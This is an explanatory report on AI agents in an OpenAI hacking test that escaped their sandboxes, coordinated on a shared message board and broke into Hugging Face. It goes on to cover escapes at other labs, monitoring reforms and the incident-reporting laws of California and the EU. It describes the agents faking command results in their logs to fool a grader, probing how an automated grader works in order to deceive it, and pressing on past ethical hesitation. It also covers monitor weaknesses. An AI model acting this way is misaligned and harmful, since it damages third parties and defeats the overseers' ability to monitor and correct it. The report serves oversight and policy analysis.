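OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Neither took payment from OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents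 involved ran on the unreleased internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym asks each agent to capture a "flag", a piece of text that it should be able to get only by breaking into a target program. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper, and they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flag. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked, so that they could fool it, although early news coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first night and got full marks.

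The agents' aim was trivial, so a responder who graded the incident by motive would have put it near the bottom of any scale. This is a good reason to grade incidents by which barriers the agents cross. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the barriers. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the board. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, though a few refused on ethical grounds.

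The investigators also found that agents had made the log show a false result for a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, which the agents intended for the automated grader and not for people. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts OpenAI handed over, unless the monitors use a separate record. The discrepancy matters because staff cannot reliably apply a threshold for agents' behaviour if the logs are unreliable.

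OpenAI did not end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, six days before OpenAI's next alert.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They interviewed nine researchers and read transcripts that OpenAI had selected, but they could not run the internal model. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they mark in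 the text.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, so the investigators covered neither the May warning nor the July 19 alert. The June 27 alert fell within that period, but the seven agreed questions concerned the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. The agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies were. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Apart from what employees told the Times, the account of who knew what and when therefore comes only from OpenAI.

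METR had asked for more access a few weeks earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR wanted several kinds of access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. In this case it got the interviews and the transcripts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report wanted AI companies to grant the sort of access that the NTSB has after a plane crash, and suggested a law requiring it for incidents above some level of severity.

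Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it was one in that OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted records of its models' reasoning within weeks of an embarrassing failure. But the most useful part of the NTSB's investigation of the Washington collision was its examination of decisions by the FAA and the Army, and nobody examined the equivalent decisions here.

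### Escapes elsewhere

OpenAI found more incidents when it reviewed its models' activity. In September it said it had notified dozens of outside parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and testing, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases involved bypassed access controls or exposed passwords. Others were what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's websites and the owners have to clean up. The company began its review with cases where its models might have got past someone's security, disrupted a service or harmed a website, and said the review would take a long time. Later that month it added that agents had sent training and test data to outside services.

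In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reported. Google made a similar disclosure in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the others to search their records or to publish what they already knew, though we can't tell which from the dates alone.

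Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to defeat a barrier to get out, Anthropic's models met none. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic still classed the behaviour as misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A company could easily have classed them as human error, since the configuration mistake was enough to explain the escape.

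METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers a way to compare such cases. It lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. Each is graded for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, decides where each case falls within its tier.

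Anthropic's four cases would score high on overreach and low on deception. The OpenAI agents of late June probably would too; they left their messages in a shared store where anybody could read them. A single severity scale might average the two axes and rate such agents as moderate. Scoring them separately shows that an agent can go far beyond its task without hiding anything.

In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it did things that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its own logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied". METR published most of this in May 2026, the same month OpenAI's internal team saw the message board. The hacking tests that followed had no such routine monitoring.

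The catalogue is weak evidence of which company's agents misbehave most. Twenty-one of its cases come from Anthropic's own documents and three from a single OpenAI blog post, a difference that mainly reflects how much each company had published. NHTSA's crash counts also depend on how much each company discloses.

### How many such alerts were harmless?

OpenAI has not said how many alerts like the June 27 one its staff had previously cleared, or how many of those turned out to be harmless. Without those numbers, nobody can judge how bad the decision was.

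Agents try to cheat on tests too often for every attempt to justify a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. At Sol's rate, a run of 20,000 agents would include about 2,500 attempts. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and judged only 18 incidents interesting enough for the catalogue. Scanning a network is also normal in a hacking test, and in June the staff had no earlier example of agents attacking another company on their own. OpenAI calls the July break-in the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation.

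The June 27 alert concerned a narrower problem than cheating, in which agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart were communicating and using a shared service to reach machines outside their sandboxes. OpenAI's later search of its training records found that agents had only rarely improvised ways to collaborate. By the end of June, its staff had noticed the message board twice. A rule that stopped work whenever separated agents both communicated and reached outside their sandboxes in this way would have caused few halts.

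OpenAI suspended the hacking tests for about two days after the July outage, and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in. If halting after an alert loses two days of work and a break-in loses fourteen, halting saves time overall when more than one in seven such alerts would otherwise lead to a break-in. The true threshold is lower, because this calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face and treats a day of testing as equal to a day of training the company's best models, which is worth much more. The calculation also assumes that a halt prevents the break-in, but the July pause did not, so it achieved almost nothing.

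OpenAI had responded more strictly to the same kind of behaviour in another part of the company, where it did not decide to carry on. The day before it admitted its part in the attack, it described another internal model that kept trying to break out of its sandbox and get around restrictions. By Mowshowitz's account, the company took that model offline for months while it developed new protections. Employees were using the model in their own work, where OpenAI's monitoring was strongest.

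### The new rules

OpenAI is now writing the severity scale it lacked, which will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Its examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls. These can all happen before any damage is done, so staff won't have to wait for damage to escalate them. The events of May 26 and June 27 would both have qualified. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for training runs, which will determine whether staff contain a problem at once, correct it while the run continues, or correct it before the next run.

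OpenAI now requires monitors that read the models' reasoning to cover all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to prove the alert false or pause the activity. OpenAI is working on software that would automatically end a test if nobody answers the page.

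The weak point of the new rule is the word "false". On June 27 the responders worked out what was happening and judged it acceptable. Staff could repeat that decision under the new rule if they may dismiss an alert as false because a hacking test was bound to set it off. OpenAI could close this gap by specifying that an alert is false only if the monitor made an error, and that explaining why the agents acted as they did is not enough.

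Pressure to read the rule loosely will depend on how often the monitors are wrong. Suppose a run has 30,000 agents and the monitors wrongly flag one in 10,000 as a most severe case. Staff get three false pages, which they can probably handle. If the monitors wrongly flag one in 1,000, staff get 30 false pages, and they have half an hour to clear each one before the whole run has to pause. Staff in that position usually find a way to raise the threshold.

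OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In October it gave a more precise estimate from replaying the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But in OpenAI's own timeline, agents reached the outside internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 76 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. If the alert came only 30-odd hours before the breach, agents had already been getting online for almost two days. OpenAI may be counting from a later escape, on the night of July 9, when an agent took over the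 machine hosting its sandbox and then got past the network controls.

A replay is also a generous test, because OpenAI had by then used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour. A recording of one incident also cannot show how many harmless runs the same settings would have interrupted. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood later reviewed the monitoring in place up to July 21 and found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid it.

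An event in September was a better test of the system, because OpenAI could not have prepared for it in detail. During training, a model used a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

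## California's reporting law and the hacks it did not cover

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should hear within half an hour when a monitor catches an agent doing something worrying, but the law determines whether the company must also tell a government. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first U.S. state law to require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain failures. On August 10, about three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a state official told a legislative hearing that the break-in had not been serious enough to require a report.

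The law's reporting requirement is much narrower than newspaper readers might have expected. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies would have to report.

### The four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to companies that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed in a September analysis. The committee had analysed and amended a broader version of the bill in July.

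| What happens | When it counted in the July 2025 version | When it counts in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | If it causes harm | If it causes harm, under a narrower definition of the risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if this causes death or bodily injury |
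| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Always, outside a test designed to elicit it | Outside such a test, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Always | Never |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

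The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

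A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. It can share the reports with the governor, the legislature and other state departments, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

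### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report pointed to other fields where governments collect reports of equipment malfunctions and near misses.

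The July version of SB 53 partly followed that approach. It required a report whenever someone stole a model's weights or a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. At the July hearing, Wiener also agreed to add the clause on danger thresholds. That clause would probably have required a report to the state on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and another on Astra in September. OpenAI published both ratings anyway, but the clause would also have covered a developer that preferred not to publish.

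At the same hearing, legislators lowered the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. This widened the law, but no publicly known failure of an AI model has come close to either number. By September, legislators had cut back the clauses that covered more likely events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the July version would have required the developer to report it within 15 days. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to someone's injury or death.

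The committee's September analysis says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it doesn't connect each change to a particular group. Several changes match objections that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups made in July. The groups asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and complained that ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack", a phrase in the July definition of dangerous capabilities. Legislators dropped the phrase, so a model that helps a human hacker cause $2 billion of damage probably falls outside the definition, because a person is directing it.

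The trade groups also objected to a phrase that counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and legislators removed it too. Under the July wording, many small thefts by the same agents could have added up to $1 billion. Under the law, those thefts would be added together only if the state treated them as one incident, and the law doesn't define where an incident begins and ends.

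The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, argued more generally that the bill would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The final text largely follows that view, since three of its four clauses require actual harm. Yet according to the September analysis, the reports are still meant to find potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. A threshold based mostly on actual harm is poorly suited to that purpose.

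Wiener had little room to refuse changes to SB 53. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Wiener as saying that he worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". Anthropic supported SB 53, but the Chamber of Progress still opposed it after the changes.

### The Hugging Face hack, clause by clause

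At the August 10 hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the clauses are easy to apply. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't cover the hack, because there are no reports that it injured anyone. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight, which are two of the three things listed under catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

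The July 2025 version would probably have covered the hack, because it counted loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and they had taken passwords and internal data from Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that copying data doesn't damage or destroy it, but Hugging Face still had to repair its systems.

It is harder to tell whether the deception clause covered the hack. SB 53 excludes incidents during an evaluation only in that clause, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED and Mission Local both suggest that it excludes incidents during evaluations in general. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into software, so the exclusion probably didn't apply, even though the hack began in a test.

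The outside investigators also found that agents had tried to deceive an automated grader by putting false results in their logs. OpenAI's grader wasn't checking for such things, but the clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" monitoring, which could include a failed attempt.

The last condition is the main obstacle. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law does not define "materially increased" or specify a baseline. An attack on another company by about 700 agents is evidence of increased risk on any ordinary reading, but the clause links the risk to the deception. The false entries were small, obvious experiments that did little to help the attack, and the agents got out by exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. Snow's answer was therefore probably right, although he gave it before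 the investigators published their finding about the logs in late August. The developer makes the first judgement under the law and could honestly reach the same conclusion.

Legislators may not have had this sort of event in mind. The law's findings, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. OpenAI had not deployed the main model behind the attack. SB 53 does cover internal use, since the reporting form includes a question about it, but a failure inside a laboratory is less likely to injure anyone directly than one after deployment.

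According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which, Reuters reported, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches. In a case like this one, the victim could therefore be legally required to disclose the breach while the developer whose agents did the hacking is not.

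### From the hearing to the November report

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August, after the attack, they publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so. The audits in SB 1047 might have exposed the lack of monitoring during OpenAI's tests, but only if the auditors had looked at tests of unreleased models.

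On September 18 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by November 16. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks. He also asked for ways to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch", both similar to parts of the bill he had vetoed.

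The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16, and Newsom presented it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the report's main proposals. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license independent auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting developers choose their own. A METR staff member had told legislators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

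California's proposal would also let the state order a company to shut down a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. This would be a precursor-based red line with published conditions, which the federal order against Fable 5 lacked.

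The events of July can be used to test these proposals. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that something had taken over the store of software packages their agents used. If the law had covered that discovery, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on July 7, the day OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The shorter deadline could have mattered, but only if the law had also defined incidents more broadly and an official had been able to question the restart that same day. Because the responders did not yet understand what the agents were doing, the report would have described a crashed server and an account nobody recognised.

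That is also too little evidence for a shutdown order. By the time OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, Hugging Face had already locked them out. Licensed auditors with continuing access to OpenAI's tests would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in, because the agents' message board had existed since May.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Tino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the progress on independent evaluation. He had helped lead the expert group on which SB 53 was based.

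In the same week as the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had earlier announced an investigation of the hack, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The suit concerns liability for the damage, so it can go ahead even though OpenAI had no duty to report. A lawsuit also lets the state demand records, but only after an attack is public, while a reporting duty is meant to bring information in sooner.

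### The case against a lower threshold

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because agents cheat on tests so often that if the state asked for a report on every attempt to get around a restriction, the few that mattered would be hard to find.

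"Loss of control" is also a vague phrase. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Some people would call this a loss of control and others a software bug, so developers applying the same wording could disagree about whether to report it.

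The trade groups argued in 2025 that even 15 days might be too short for a company to gather all the facts. The July hack gives this argument some support, because OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security problem and an early report could have been misleading. SB 53 partly addresses the objection by letting a developer amend its report later. The trade groups also warned that hackers and foreign governments would want to steal the state's files on the weaknesses of AI models, and a wider reporting duty would put more such files in one place.

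A lower threshold could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that searches its records thoroughly will have to file more reports than one that doesn't. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and notified dozens of outside parties without being ordered to by California. If each finding had carried a possible penalty, its lawyers might have advised a narrower search. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has a similar weakness, which Consumer Reports suggested fixing by requiring companies to look for incidents. That requirement would help here too.

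Voluntary disclosure has not worked well enough to settle the argument, though. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. OpenAI spoke publicly only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

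Legislators could avoid much of the vagueness by basing the threshold on a fact that staff can check, such as whether a model got into somebody else's system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's four break-ins, but not cheating inside a sandbox or the visa applications, which used a form anyone may open. Judging by OpenAI's own review, the rule might bring in dozens of reports from one large developer, which a small office could read. The rule would miss the July 5 takeover of OpenAI's package store, because the store was OpenAI's own. To catch events like that, the state would have to rely on auditors or ask for less detailed reports on a wider range of incidents.

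Some critics see a different gap in the law, which is its focus on the largest models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that rules aimed only at those models could give the public a false sense of security, and the trade groups repeated the point against SB 53. Matias and Zhang (2026) have since made a related argument for more regulation in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Anyone can run such models on their own machines, so often no developer can notice an incident, and Matias and Zhang want independent reporting of such incidents.

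### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set its threshold at harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage, much like SB 53 before the July hearing. It gave developers 72 hours to report and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat. New York has since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Developers can therefore apply the same test in both states, but neither state's definition covers a hack like the one in July. If California widens its definition, New York will have to decide again whether to follow.

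The federal government acted after the visa applications came to light. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The day after that appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two Californian members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret it, and Khanna said regulation belongs at the federal level. But Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so for now the states' definitions matter more.

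### What the first summary can tell

No report under SB 53 is publicly known, but the reports are confidential, so some may exist. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also called it "no secret" that none of the leading companies met the thresholds for a report when the law passed.

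The Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and the legislature its first annual summary on January 1, 2027. The summary will contain only anonymous totals, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If the total is zero incidents, legislators will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report, or the definition excluded what did happen. The Army's record of no near misses around Washington's airport was ambiguous in the same way. If the total is one or two, the office may struggle to say anything useful without identifying the company involved, because few companies train models large enough for the law to apply.

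*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, and says that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state may already have more information than the summary will show. About every three months, the largest developers must send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. OpenAI's tests might appear in those summaries, which are also confidential.

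## The European Union's rules on serious incidents

California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack to them. The company did file a serious incident report in the European Union, but Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU's AI Act may not have required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the hack reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Act has two reporting duties for different products, and an attack by agents in an internal test does not fit easily under either.

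### Two duties for two kinds of product

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid, must report serious incidents to a national authority. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

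The details of the second duty are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The people who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years.

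The two duties also started at different times. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Article 73 was due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page still gives the original date. If that is right, companies must already report incidents involving high-risk systems, 16 months before most of the other rules for those systems apply, though a company could reasonably doubt whether it has to report yet.

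The Commission has not cleared up the doubt. It published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, partly to explain terms that, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry had criticised as confusing. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission seems not to have published one by early December.

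Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model now reports incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. OpenAI would therefore report to the same office whether the duty applied to its model or to a high-risk system it built on that model.

### The definition and the deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

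- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines under Article 73. The deadlines in the Code run from the day a developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the AI led to | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
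|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If an AI system misreads a scan, and a doctor who trusts the result sends home a patient who then dies, the death counts as a serious incident because the system's error led to the doctor's decision. With a general-purpose model the chain can be longer, because the hospital may have bought its software from a firm that built it on another company's model. The Code therefore requires model developers to tell such firms, and users, how to report incidents to the developers.

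The Code also requires a company to report once it has established, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. Suppose a model controls a power station's turbines, one of them destroys itself, and the logs show a strange command a minute earlier. The developer would have to report even if engineers had not yet ruled out a worn part as the cause.

Both phrases lower the standard of proof for the cause, but one of the listed harms must still have occurred. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition further. If an AI error blacked out a city for a day before engineers restored the power, a literal reader could conclude that the disruption was reversible and therefore not a serious incident, though it might still be one if people were seriously hurt.

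### What goes in a report

Under the Code, the initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's role, the developer's response, and anything the developer thinks the authorities should do. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

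Signatories also have to look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Consumer Reports wanted a similar duty for American carmakers.

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The term appears in only one of the nine items a developer must eventually report about a serious incident, as an example of patterns that may be connected with the incident. So the AI Office receives data on near misses only from companies that have already had a serious incident, possibly weeks after the initial report. The item also covers only patterns that a developer finds while monitoring a model on the market, so it would not have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, during training.

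### The July hacks and the text

Article 73 almost certainly didn't apply to the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI's test agents were not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 might have applied, but it is unclear whether the hack caused one of the four listed harms. There are no reports of injuries, and a site that hosts AI models and datasets is probably not critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is more plausible, since Hugging Face had to repair its systems, but the agents mainly copied data and the Act doesn't define how much damage is serious. If the copied data included personal details of people in the EU, the hack might also have breached data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

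The Code fits the hack much better, because its five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks. But where the Code uses a term defined in the Act, the Act's definition prevails, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. The five-day deadline could therefore apply only to cyberattacks that also cause one of the four harms, or, on a looser reading, to any serious cyberattack. The Code's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, favours the looser reading.

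On that reading, OpenAI had until July 24, five days after its staff traced the attack to its own agents. California would have given it until August 3 if the state's law had covered the hack. Both deadlines depend on when the developer finds out, so a company that traces an attack slowly gets more time.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development work on a model before its release, and some lawyers argue that this covers the hacking tests. The exemption is a weaker defence for the use of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the total, because that model was on the market by the end of July. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody at OpenAI planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face.

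A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a middle position. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. This reading lets the Commission act on the worst cases, but only after containment has failed. The exemption would still have covered the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, unless those events affected the EU market.

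The official's test also fits Anthropic's incidents poorly, because its models got internet access through a configuration mistake rather than by escaping. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the mistake to Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, and reports that Claude got into three organisations by fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. These cases count if the test is whether a model had an effect outside the laboratory, but not if the model has to break out.

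### The Commission's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering the safety and security of general-purpose models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

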